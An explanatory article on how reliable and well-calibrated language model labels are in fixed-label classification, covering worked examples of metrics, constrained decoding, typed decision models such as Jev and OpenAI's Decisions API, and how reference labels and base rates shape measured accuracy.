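# Reliability and calibration of language model verdicts in fixed-label classification

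## What a fixed-label verdict is and how it is used

Fixed-label classification assigns each input to one category from a predefined list. Spam filters have done this for decades, using statistical classifiers trained for that one job. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do it from a written instruction. The caller supplies an input (such as a message or a patient record), an instruction that explains what to decide, and a *label set*, the list of allowed answers. The model returns one label, its *verdict*. Many systems also return a *confidence score*, a number meant to express how likely the verdict is to be right.

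The verdict usually goes to a program. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) gives typical cases: which queue a support ticket belongs in, whether a retrieved passage answers a question, and whether a command is safe to run. The program needs one of a few known values rather than a paragraph of prose, plus a score to compare with a cut-off, called the *threshold*.

Online platforms can use such verdicts to decide which posts to take down and which to show a moderator. Hospitals can use them to sort incoming cases by urgency. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) examined a related task, in which Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, receives a patient record and returns one permitted label for each clinical condition. Social scientists can use verdicts to assign each free-text survey answer to a theme and then count the themes. A newer use is screening the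 commands an AI agent writes. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes an engineer at Datadog, a software-monitoring company, who says his team scores the risk of such commands before running them. It also quotes Box, a document-storage company that routes business documents by verdict and sends the lower-confidence cases to human reviewers. Passing a doubtful case to a human or a stronger model is called *escalation*.

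### One message from prompt to action

Suppose a company's support inbox receives 10,000 messages, and 100 of them threaten physical harm to someone. Those 100 are truly "high risk" and the other 9,900 are "not high risk". The share of cases that truly carry a label is its *base rate*, so the base rate of "high risk" here is 1%. For each message the company's software fills in a *prompt*, the text that goes to the model:

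```
You label messages sent to a company's support inbox.

A message is "high risk" if it threatens physical harm to any person,
including the writer. Every other message is "not high risk".

The model must reply with one JSON object and no other text, with the label first and the confidence second. The confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the label is correct.

Format: {"label": "high risk" or "not high risk", "confidence": number}

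<message>
My refund is three weeks late. If it isn't here by Friday I am coming
to your office and somebody is going to be sorry.
</message>
```

JSON is a text format that programs can parse. The model's whole reply is one line:

```
{"label": "high risk", "confidence": 0.85}
```

The layout resembles the prompts in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, where Cook and Song (2026) compared eleven models on five classification datasets. They also put the input between tags and, in one version, asked for the label before the confidence.

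The software reads the two fields and acts on them. With a threshold of 0.80, it might send any verdict that scores lower to a reviewer. If the score is 0.80 or more, it might alert security staff at once for a "high risk" verdict and file a "not high risk" one. This message scored 0.85, so it sets off the alert, but at 0.75 it would have waited for a reviewer.

A threshold can also produce the verdict itself. Typed decision models return probabilities over the caller's options and no free text, so the reply to a yes-or-no question may contain no label. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) sent OpenAI's Decisions API an image and asked whether it contained any mammals. The API returned a probability of 0.0 and left the yes or no to the caller. The choice of threshold then matters a good deal. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) describes a hypothetical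 model that gives every faulty case a score of 0.40 and every sound one 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 sorts the cases perfectly, while the common default of 0.50 catches none of the faulty ones.

A probability of this kind applies to a label and must be converted to give a confidence score for the verdict. With two labels, for example, if a message has a 0.10 probability of being high risk, the verdict is "not high risk" and the confidence is 0.90.

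### Tokens, temperature and examples

A language model writes its reply in small pieces called *tokens*, which may be short words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, describe the procedure as a loop: start from the text so far, choose the next token according to the model's probabilities, append it, and repeat. To get those probabilities, the model first computes a raw score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into numbers that sum to one:

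p(token) = exp(z / T) / (sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens)

*T* is the *temperature*, a setting that widens or narrows the gaps between probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the same formula for typed decision models, with whole options in place of tokens.

In the inbox example, the first token after the opening quotation mark determines the verdict, because "high risk" and "not high risk" differ from that token on. Suppose "high" has a score of 2, "not" has a score of 0, and every other token has a negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of "high" and "not" are 0.88 and 0.12. Halving the temperature changes them to 0.98 and 0.02, and doubling it changes them to 0.73 and 0.27. "High" is always more likely, but if the software picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, about 12 runs in 100 at a temperature of 1 will begin with "not"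 and give the same message the opposite verdict.

*Greedy decoding* removes randomness by always taking the most probable token. Sampling approaches this as the temperature falls towards zero. Cook and Song used greedy decoding throughout, except for one method in which they drew ten replies per input at a temperature of 0.5 and took the majority label. Callers can't always set the temperature. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields* (2026), the October 2026 version of the interface to Anthropic's Claude models refuses any request that sets a temperature, even at its default value, though callers can stay on an older version that accepts it.

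The 0.85 in the JSON reply is also text. The model generates it token by token after the label, and it need not match the 0.88 probability the model assigned to the word "high".

The prompt above is *zero-shot*, meaning it contains rules but no solved cases. A *few-shot* prompt would also include solved cases, such as three earlier messages with their correct labels, before the new message. Cook and Song tested only zero-shot prompts and say that adding examples might improve the results but require more computing.

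### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Scoring a verdict requires a *reference label*, which is treated as the correct answer and usually comes from human annotators or a later outcome. A company may already have reference labels in its records. Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, mentions support systems that record which team resolved each ticket, and recommends checking that such a record answers the same question the model will get, and that it is correct, before using it as a label.

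Suppose the company has reference labels for all 10,000 messages. The model marks 200 of them "high risk", and 80 of those really are.

| | Truly high risk | Truly not high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict "high risk" | 80 (true positives) | 120 (false positives) | 200 |
| Verdict "not high risk" | 20 (false negatives) | 9,780 (true negatives) | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

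*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that match the reference label. Here it is (80 + 9,780) / 10,000, or 98.6%. A rule that marks every message "not high risk" would have a higher accuracy, 99.0%, while finding no threats.

Two other measures describe performance on the rare label. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are truly high risk, here 80 out of 200, or 0.40. *Recall* is the share of truly high-risk messages that the model flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Raising one tends to lower the other. If the company raises its threshold so that the model flags only 60 messages, 50 of them correctly, precision rises to 0.83 and recall falls to 0.50.

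*F1* folds the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. A rule that flags all 10,000 messages has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.01. The ordinary average of these is 0.51, but F1 is 0.02. F1 is 0.53 for the model in the table and 0.63 for the stricter threshold, even though the stricter setting misses 50 threats and the other misses 20. A company that fears a missed threat far more than a false alarm should not accept that ranking. Husain and Saha warn against maximizing F1 blindly, and for an automated alerting system they would want precision and recall each to be at least 80%, which neither setting here achieves.

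When there are more than two labels, researchers often compute F1 for each label and average the results, which gives *macro-F1*. A label with ten cases then counts as much as a label with ten thousand.

*Kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects accuracy for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

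In the table, the model flags 2% of messages and the reference labels flag 1%. If the two were independent, both would flag 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 of messages and both would clear 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, so chance agreement is 0.9704. Observed agreement is 0.986, so kappa is (0.986 − 0.9704) / (1 − 0.9704), or about 0.53. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the rule that never flags anything gets 0.

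Kappa depends on the base rate, so comparing it across datasets is risky. If half the messages were high risk and the model flagged half of them, the same 98.6% accuracy would give a kappa of 0.97. The formula works for any two sets of labels on the same cases, so researchers use it to measure agreement with a reference, between two annotators, or between two runs of one model.

### Different questions about the same verdict

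These figures all concern whether verdicts are right. Anyone who plans to build software on the verdicts also needs to know other things, and each requires its own test.

| Question | Property | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the verdict right? | Accuracy | Reference labels |
| Does the same prompt give the same verdict again? | Repeatability | A second run |
| Does the verdict survive a rewording of the prompt? | Prompt sensitivity | Several wordings |
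| Are verdicts with a score of 0.9 right nine times in ten? | Calibration | Scores and reference labels |
| Do right verdicts get higher scores than wrong ones? | Discrimination | Scores and reference labels |
| Do the probabilities for related questions fit together? | Coherence | Several linked questions |

Repeatability, prompt sensitivity and coherence are easy to test because they require no reference labels. For the same reason, a good result can easily be mistaken for evidence of accuracy.

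A classifier with its labels swapped can be perfectly repeatable and still get every verdict wrong. In a set of 10,000 messages, it would mark all 100 threats "not high risk" and all 9,900 harmless messages "high risk" on every run and under every wording of the prompt.

If the rule that never flags anything attaches a score of 0.99 to every verdict, it is perfectly calibrated on these messages, because 99% of its verdicts are correct. It is also perfectly repeatable. But it misses all 100 threats, and because its scores are all equal, no threshold can send those threats to a reviewer without also sending the other 9,900 messages.

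Real systems are less extreme, but they too can have one of these properties without the others. Tang and Zheng cite a September 2026 test of Jev in which 4 of 510 labels changed on an identical repeat. Agreement of more than 99% shows that the verdicts were highly repeatable, but not how many were correct. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) found that label names mainly determined the answers of several open models, even when the caller had defined each label. A company using such a model could get different verdicts by rewording a label, for example from "high risk" to "urgent", without changing its definition.

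The confidence score that Jev returns is a rescaled probability. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* gives the formula as (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), where *K* is the number of labels and *p* is the top probability. For two labels, a probability of 0.90 becomes a score of 0.80, and an even split becomes 0. A program that treats this 0.80 as an 80% chance of being right misreads the score, however good the model is.

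The method with better calibration can have worse discrimination. Cook and Song compared two ways of scoring verdicts, averaging results over nine Gemma and Qwen models. In the first, the model stated its confidence after the label, on a five-step scale from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident". The second added up the log-probabilities of each label's tokens. Verdicts were right 72.3% of the time with either method. Stated confidence was closer to the real accuracy, with an average gap of 15 percentage points, compared with 22 for the token probabilities. But a randomly chosen right verdict scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one with a probability of 0.64 for stated confidence, compared with 0.76 for the token probabilities. A company that wants its reviewers to see the most likely mistakes first would therefore do better with the token probabilities, despite their larger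 gap.

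## How the answer is restricted to the label set

The inbox company's software can act only on "high risk" and "not high risk", but a language model might answer "medium risk", "threat", or a paragraph that weighs both sides. Developers first handled this by asking for a label and cleaning up the model's output. Later methods block unwanted words while the model is writing, and the newest produce no text.

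### Asking for a label and parsing the text

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), a third-party explainer, gives an example of this clean-up. In September 2026 Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, received a support ticket about failed payouts and a list of four teams, one of them "billing". It replied with a bulleted list whose first line gave the team as "Billing (handles payouts and payments)". To match that line to the label, a program needs a *parser*, a set of rules that here would have to drop the bullet and the bracketed text and ignore the capital letter.

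Parsers can fail without warning. One that searches the reply for "high risk" will also find those words inside "not high risk", and security staff will then investigate a harmless message. If it looks for "not high risk" first, it will still misread "this is not a high risk message". When a parser finds no label, the software can query the model again, which takes more time and money, or drop the case. Dropping cases can inflate the test score, because the messages that draw rambling replies may well be the hard ones.

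### JSON schemas

The inbox prompt asks for JSON, which makes the reply easier to parse but leaves the model free to write "medium risk" in the label field. A *JSON schema* is a machine-readable description of what each field may contain. For the inbox it could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "label": {"enum": ["high risk", "not high risk"]},
    "confidence": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1}
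  },
  "required": ["label", "confidence"]
}
```

The word "enum" introduces the list of allowed values. A program can use the schema to check a finished reply and reject a bad one, or it can enforce the schema while the model writes. Only enforcement guarantees a permitted label on the first attempt. Neither method checks whether the content is accurate, so a confidence of 0.01 would pass just as 0.85 does.

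### Constrained decoding

Software enforces the label set through *constrained decoding*. At each step, it works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted reply and sets the raw score of every other token to minus infinity. This is called *masking*. It reduces theblocked tokens' probability to zero, and the remaining probabilities scale up to sum to one. Tang and Zheng point out that a choice among a few options is the simplest case of this technique, which can also enforce whole grammars, such as those of programming languages.

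Suppose a hotel sorts its reviews into "very positive" and "very negative", and each word is one token. The two labels form a tree that starts with "very" and branches into "positive" and "negative". A guest writes, "The room was fine, but nobody answered the phone for two days." The numbers below are invented.

| Step | Probabilities before the mask | Probabilities after the mask |
|---|---|---|
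| First token | "negative" 0.60, "mixed" 0.25, "very" 0.05, all others 0.10 | "very" 1.00 |
| Second token, after "very" | "disappointing" 0.50, "negative" 0.30, "positive" 0.02, all others 0.18 | "negative" 0.94, "positive" 0.06 |

At the first step, the mask leaves only "very", although the model gave it a probability of 0.05. At the second step, the mask leaves two tokens with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, and renormalizing raises the likelier one to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02) = 0.94. The model returns "very negative", which doesn't need a parser.

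The 0.94 compares the two labels only with each other. Before masking, the model gave them a combined probability of 0.05 × 0.32, or 0.016. The other 98.4% went to replies that the hotel had ruled out. Most of that went to "negative", so the verdict is sensible here, but a program that receives only "very negative, 0.94" can't distinguish this case from one in which the 98.4% went to replies with a quite different meaning.

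### Single-letter codes

The hotel can avoid the tree by giving each label a letter, such as A for "very positive" and B for "very negative". The model then needs only one token to answer, and a single step gives the probability of every label. Software can read the raw scores of "A" and "B" at the answer position and rescale them into probabilities without generating any text.

Restricting the answer to the label set requires no special training. SemIf-4B, one of the open systems that Tang and Zheng list, uses Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B model unmodified and takes its answer from the scores the model gives the option letters. In Ibrahim and Zaki's (2026) comparison on social-science annotation, a model of the same size, without special training and used in the same way, had the highest median macro-F1 of the open decision systems.

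When a model answers with letters, it must keep track of which letter stands for which label, and Cook and Song found that single-token labels lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Some models also favor a letter because of its position in the list. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (Kourtis and Xilouris, 2026) describes AnyJev, a tool from Nokia Applied Research that counters this by rotating the order of the options, averaging the results, and dividing out the preference that a model shows for each option regardless of the input.

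### Typed decision models

A typed decision model is a product built on this kind of reading. TypeSafe released the first commercial one, Jev, in mid-September 2026. The caller sends the material to be judged, which TypeSafe calls the *state*, with one or more questions and the options for each. Jev answers the questions in parallel, each without reference to the others, so extra questions add little time. In one study that Tang and Zheng review, asking for all 17 labels of a contract instead of one raised the median response time from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds.

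OpenAI opened a public beta of its Decisions API on October 6, 2026 and made it generally available on October 22. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) says the API was built with GPT-6 Luna, one of the company's language models, for questions with "bounded answers". Willison noted that it has the same three question types as Jev.

| | Jev | Decisions API |
|---|---|---|
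| Yes or no | Noul: a number from 0 to 1 | Predicate: probability that a condition is true |
| One option from a list | Choice: the option, all probabilities, a confidence value | Choice: one of the caller's options |
| A level on a scale | Score: the score, all probabilities, a confidence value | Score: a rating against ordered levels |
| Input | Text | Text and images |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.042 | $0.10 |

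Ganglani (2026), in *OpenAI Decisions API Tutorial [2026]* shows all three types in one request. A customer writes that a package arrived with a shattered screen and asks for a refund. The predicate asks whether the message is an explicit refund request. The choice question asks for the main issue, from "shipping_damage", "billing", "setup_help" and "other". The score question asks for severity, with a one-line description of each level. Rivals followed quickly, and by October 20 Husain and Saha could also test decision models from Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare.

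Jev's confidence value needs care. *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide, reproduces a sample reply from TypeSafe's documentation, about a customer who has spent three days failing to connect a payment account. Asked which team should handle it, Jev gave "technical" a probability of 0.840, "billing" 0.159 and "sales" 0.001. Its confidence value was 0.596. The formula that *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* gives for this value produces 0.76 here, so it can't be the one behind this reply. A different formula fits much better:

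confidence = 1 − H / ln K, where H = −(sum of p × ln p over all options)

*H* is the *entropy*, which is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when the options share it equally, and *K* is the number of options. For the sample reply the result is 0.594, and rounding in the three published probabilities can explain the difference from 0.596. The choice of formula matters when setting a threshold, because with two labels and a top probability of 0.90, the entropy formula gives 0.53 while the other gives 0.80. Jev also returns the probabilities, so a program can avoid this problem by comparing them with its threshold.

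In TypeSafe's launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, founder Almeida (2026) states that every answer comes with "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" and that higher confidence means higher accuracy. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) replies that no vendor can promise this for data it has never seen. If two companies define spam identically but receive very different mail, Jev will still give both the same probability for the same message.

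Outsiders can't check how Jev arrives at its numbers. TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but Tang and Zheng report that the company has not made the architecture, training data or reward public and publishes no results on public benchmarks. TypeSafe describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM". In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) sent Jev 10,000 requests to infer its design, and thinks that Jev retains the knowledge of a pretrained language model and reads probabilities from that model's internal state. Tang and Zheng conclude that the evidence can neither confirm nor refute TypeSafe's account.

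OpenAI names the underlying model and describes a predicate's number as an estimate of the probability that a condition is true. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* gives speed and price figures and quotes customers on accuracy, but it does not include calibration results or explain how the API derives a probability from Luna. Ganglani advises developers to treat the number as a signal they have to validate.

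Tang and Zheng describe three ways that open systems can restrict an answer to the label set. Some models restrict their next-token probabilities to the allowed answers, such as letter codes. Laya, a smaller model that generates no text, places a marker beside each option and scores the marker. Open-Jev averages its internal representation of each option's name and definition, then scores the average.

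### Whether restriction only tidies the output

All these methods guarantee a permitted label, but it may differ from the one the model would have given without the restriction. Masking is the clearest case. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park et al., 2024) showed that masking can change the relative probabilities of the permitted outputs.

This doesn't happen in the hotel's two-label tree. Both labels begin with "very", so the mask leaves their ratio at 0.30 to 0.02. Suppose the hotel adds "neutral" as a third label, and a guest writes "Breakfast took an hour. Otherwise an ordinary stay." The model gives "very" a probability of 0.60 as the first token, mainly because it would go on to write "very slow" or "very average". It gives "neutral" 0.30. After "very", it gives "positive" 0.10 and "negative" 0.05.

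| Label | Probability before any mask | Share among the three labels | Probability under masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| very positive | 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| very negative | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| neutral | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.33 |

Of the three labels, "neutral" is by far the most probable. But at the first step the mask allows only "very" and "neutral", and rescales their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. This rescaling ignores the 85% of continuations after "very" that the mask will block at the next step. Greedy decoding therefore picks "very", which rules out "neutral", and returns "very positive".

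This problem is easy to fix for a short list of labels by computing the full probability of each label and then rescaling, which gives the third column of the table. A programming language permits too many outputs for this method, so Park and colleagues instead sample repeatedly and use what they learned from earlier samples about blocked continuations to correct the early steps. Letter codes avoid the problem because the model produces each one in a single step.

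However, the most probable option letter at the first position of a model's response may not match the answer the model goes on to write. Wang and colleagues, in *"My Answer is C"* (2024), compared the two in chat-tuned models and found that they disagreed in more than 60% of cases in the worst settings. A model might begin with "I" or "The", or begin a refusal, and the small probabilities left for "A" and "B" are then a poor guide to the answer several words later.

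In a September 2026 paper included in Tang and Zheng's review, Zhou and colleagues held the model's weights fixed and found that reading the option letters gave exactly the same answer as letting the model write, whenever the written answer was valid. This does not contradict the earlier point, because if "B" is the model's most probable first token out of its whole vocabulary, it must also be the most probable of the permitted letters. The methods can differ only where the model would have started with something else. The whole accuracy gain that Zhou and colleagues measured, 1.88 percentage points on a set of science questions, came from replies that were invalid as written. A developer can check for trouble by adding up the probabilities of the permitted letters before masking. If the sum is close to one, restriction has changed very little.

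### The dispute over format and reasoning

Format rules may also make the model less capable. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) started this debate by testing models of the time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on the same tasks with and without format rules. The rules lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and stricter formats generally lowered it more. Results on classification tasks were mixed, and JSON sometimes helped.

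"Let Me Speak Freely?" included a task that asked models to join the last letters of several words. GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before it had done any reasoning. This explains JSON mode's lower accuracy on the task at least as well as the JSON syntax does.

The company .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software and so has an interest in the outcome, replied in November 2024 that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for the structured and free-form conditions. It reran the reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with matched prompts that let the model reason inside the structure, and structured output scored slightly higher. The method in *CRANE* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) lets the model reason in free text and applies the grammar only to the final answer. On symbolic reasoning problems,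 it beat both ordinary constrained decoding and unconstrained writing by up to 10 percentage points.

These results are compatible if most of the harm comes from losing the reasoning before the answer rather than from restricting the answer itself. If so, a company that needs careful verdicts can keep its schema and add a "reason" field before the label.

Typed decision models have no field for free-text reasoning. Kourtis and Xilouris offer them as an alternative to grammars, repeating the claim that grammars reduce accuracy by removing such reasoning, but typed models leave it out too. Tang and Zheng found Jev and similar models weak at multi-step arithmetic and at checking derivations, and suggest the missing intermediate steps as one possible cause. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* in effect accepts this limit when it compares a good question to a gut check that a knowledgeable person could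 make in a few seconds. It tells developers to split anything harder into separate questions and combine the answers in code. Tang and Zheng note that nobody had systematically measured how errors build up when developers do this.

A model can also return a permitted label that answers the wrong question. Kourtis and Xilouris trained Laya on decisions for a 5G phone network and then changed the questions. Laya still gave the answer it had learned in training to between 98% and 99.5% of these. Every reply was in the right format, but software that acted on Laya's confidence took the wrong action on up to 80% of the changed questions. The figure was at most about 14% for Jev and AnyJev, which respond to the wording of the question.

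### An input that fits no label

If someone uploads an invoice to the hotel's review form, the two-label system must still return "very positive" or "very negative". After "very", the model might give "positive" a probability of 0.0008 and "negative" 0.0002. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.80 and 0.20, so a system that escalates verdicts below 0.75 would accept this one. Such a threshold catches inputs that fit both labels about equally well, but it can't reliably catch irrelevant inputs because their rescaled probabilities can split in any way.

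The usual remedy is to add an option, such as the "other" in Ganglani's request. The inbox company might add "unclear", which would need a definition as much as the other labels do. The message "I know where you park" is legible but its meaning is uncertain, while "asdfgh" contains nothing to judge. The company probably wants a person to read the first but not the second, so a single "unclear" label would mix messages that call for different actions.

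An extra label also changes the measured accuracy. Suppose that the inbox model, which made 140 mistakes in 10,000 messages, moves 400 messages to "unclear", including 60 that it had misclassified, and keeps its other verdicts the same. Of the remaining 9,600 verdicts, 80 are wrong, so accuracy rises from 98.6% to 99.2%. If the company instead counts every "unclear" as an error, because its reference labels contain no such category, accuracy is 95.2%. Either figure is hard to interpret without the share of messages that received a verdict other than "unclear", here 96%.

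How the 400 are handled matters more. If 15 of them are threats, reviewers who read all 400 will find them, but software that groups "unclear" with "not high risk" will miss them. Jev-Mobile, a system for operating phone apps that appears in Tang and Zheng's review, handles such answers explicitly. When Jev selects an option meaning "done" or "blocked", a stronger model takes over and plans the next steps.

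Models may use an "unclear" option badly. Tang and Zheng report that for an agent using software tools, deciding whether to act was substantially harder than choosing among the actions. An "unclear" option requires a similar decision, since the model must judge whether any of the ordinary labels applies before comparing them.

Another approach is to ask a separate yes-or-no question for each label. The probabilities needn't sum to one, so the invoice can score 0.03 for "very positive" and 0.02 for "very negative", and the program can detect that neither fits. Rescaling those two numbers to sum to one would give 0.60 and 0.40 and lose that information. Separate questions may also improve calibration. In one study that simulated how populations respond to questions, probabilities from one yes-or-no question per option, rescaled afterwards, were much better calibrated than those from a single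 Choice question.

### An audit of 28 papers

Most of the 2026 evidence cited here on typed models comes from papers posted within days of Jev's release. Tang and Zheng searched the preprint site arXiv on September 24 and 25 and found 29 papers that mentioned or evaluated typed decision models. They excluded one that mentioned Jev only in a web address. The remaining 28 were all posted between September 19 and 24. Of these, 22 evaluated Jev, five built open or alternative models, and one analyzed public software projects that use Jev.

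They read every paper in full and recorded what each one compared, its results for accuracy, speed and cost, whether it tested calibration, and how it handled statistics. Software based on language models helped extract the data. A second pass, made without access to the first, checked every quantitative claim in their tables and findings against the original papers and led to two factual corrections.

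The main question was whether the typed *readout*, the step that turns a model's internal state into probabilities over the options, makes verdicts more accurate. To answer it, a study must compare a typed model with an ordinary language model whose label probabilities it reads directly. Ideally, both would have the same underlying model and training, since otherwise a better result might come from a better model. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 had no such comparison and one was unclear. When those papers used language models for comparison, they usually had the models write out a label or a probability.

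The five papers that did examine label probabilities found no independent accuracy advantage for the typed readout. Besides the results from Zhou and colleagues and from Ibrahim and Zaki, the audit cites these:

- Yu and Yao trained a dedicated typed readout and an ordinary next-token readout with the same model, data and budget. Both had an accuracy of 76.1%.
- Ren and colleagues screened phone calls for scams. A random scam call scored higher than a random genuine call with a probability of 0.950 for an ordinary model read through its label tokens and 0.974 for a group of three typed models. The difference was not statistically significant.
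- Xu added distracting text that left the correct answer unchanged. The typed interface changed its answer in 72.6% of cases and a plain label scorer on the same model in 64.9%, though on different sets of questions.

Jev was fast and cheap. Most studies measured a median response time of 0.15 to 0.45 seconds for a single request, and several reported fees tens to hundreds of times lower than those of frontier models. Some of that speed may come from processing the input once for many questions, which an ordinary model could in principle also do.

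Five papers are a weak basis for ruling out an advantage, and their matched comparisons all used small open models, because nobody outside TypeSafe can swap the readout on Jev. Every study of Jev that named a version used 1.13, so the audit can't show whether later versions behave differently. Twelve of the 27 papers gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. Several reports that Jev matched larger models came from tests too easy to separate them, such as one with 20 scientific choices, all of which both sides answered correctly. Tang and Zheng call their review an early map of the evidence. They propose a more decisive experiment that would compare open models of similar cost given no task training, ordinary training on label probabilities, or training aimed at calibrated decisions.

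## Accuracy: whether the label is right, and by whose standard

A model's accuracy depends on where the reference labels come from. For a risk label, they usually come from a written rule, expert judgment, or a record of what happened later. A verdict can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another.

### Rules, experts and later events

The customer in the inbox example threatened to come to the office if the refund did not arrive by Friday. Under the company's rule, a message is high risk if it threatens physical harm to any person, and most readers would say this one does. Suppose the company shows it to three threat assessment specialists, two of whom think the customer is only venting, and Friday passes without the customer coming to the office.

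| Standard | What "high risk" means | Label for this message | What limits even a very good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The text fits the company's definition | High risk | Cases the wording leaves open |
| Expert judgment | Specialists would treat the sender as dangerous | Not high risk, by two votes to one | Specialists disagree |
| Later event | The sender went on to hurt someone | Not high risk | The message doesn't settle what the sender will do |

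A rule is the easiest standard to check because a reader can point to the words that decide the case. But a model can apply a bad rule correctly. A threat to burn down an empty warehouse is "not high risk" under the company's definition, so a model that returns this label is accurate by that standard.

Later events are awkward to use as a standard, even though they seem the most objective. Suppose 2 in every 100 people who send such threats act on them, and nothing in the text shows which 2. Labelling all 100 messages "not high risk" is then the most accurate choice, with 98 correct verdicts, but the company would still want its security staff to see every message. The company's response also affects the record. If staff call the police and the police stop the sender at the door, no harm occurs, and a correct warning is recorded as a false alarm.

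The same ambiguity affects suicide-risk labels. Annotators following a codebook might assign "high risk" to anyone who mentions a plan, a psychiatrist might assign it after weighing the whole conversation, and a hospital might assign it to patients who went on to attempt suicide within a year. An accuracy of 90% on the codebook labels shows that a model can find mentions of a plan, but it is very weak evidence that the model can predict who will attempt suicide.

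Some reference labels come from other models. Tang and Zheng report that TypeSafe evaluates Jev against the average answer of two frontier models. A high score means that Jev's answers resemble theirs, and matching their mistakes would raise the score.

### How human disagreement caps the score

When experts supply the reference labels, their disagreements limit the accuracy a model can reach. Suppose a large pool of specialists would all agree on 700 of 1,000 messages and would split 70% to 30% between two labels on each of the other 300. For each message, the company takes its reference label from one specialist picked at random.

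A model does best by returning the majority reading every time. It will then match the reference on all 700 clear messages and about 70% of the other 300, or about 910 in total. A second specialist picked from the same pool would match it on only about 874. Two random specialists agree on a divided message with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which adds about 174 matches to the 700 clear ones.

The accuracy ceiling is therefore 91%, while the specialists agree with each other 87% of the time. A model that scores 90% here predicts the specialists' labels better than a typical specialist does, but it may be no better than they are at recognizing threats. Using the majority label from several specialists for each message would raise the ceiling, but it would cost more.

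Human agreement can also be high while models do badly. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used 5,072 answers from a German panel survey that asked people why they took part. Two survey researchers had sorted the answers into 22 categories with a kappa of 0.91, and a more senior expert had settled their disagreements. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo, all models from 2024. Only GPT-4o performed satisfactorily, and only after *fine-tuning* (further training on answers the researchers had already labeled). Without fine-tuning, the models did better on some categories than on others, which distorted their estimates of how common each reason was.

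### Rare labels

Suppose a new model labels the same 10,000 inbox messages, 100 of which are threats. It has a recall of 90% and a *false-positive rate* of 5%, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless messages.

| | Truly high risk | Truly not high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict "high risk" | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Verdict "not high risk" | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

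The 90 true alarms come with 495 false ones. Precision is 90 / 585, or 15.4%, so security staff will open between six and seven messages for every real threat they find. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because 5% of a very large group is more than 90% of a very small one. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

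Keeping the model the same and changing only the base rate gives very different results:

| Base rate of "high risk" | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |

A vendor who tests this model on equal numbers of threats and harmless messages can truthfully report a precision of 94.7%, but a customer whose messages are only 1% threats will see a precision of 15.4%. For half of its alarms to be correct at that 1% base rate, with the same recall, the model would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9% instead of 5%.

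Overall accuracy hides all of this. It is (90 + 9,405) / 10,000, or 94.95%, which can be rewritten as a weighted average:

accuracy = b × r + (1 − b) × (1 − f)

Recall has a weight of only 1% in this average. If the model stopped finding threats and kept its 495 false alarms, accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points, to 94.05%. Some researchers therefore report *balanced accuracy*, which gives the two groups equal weight and here comes to (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 92.5%. A model that found no threats would score poorly on this measure. But balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate, so readers can't tell from it that there were 495 false alarms.

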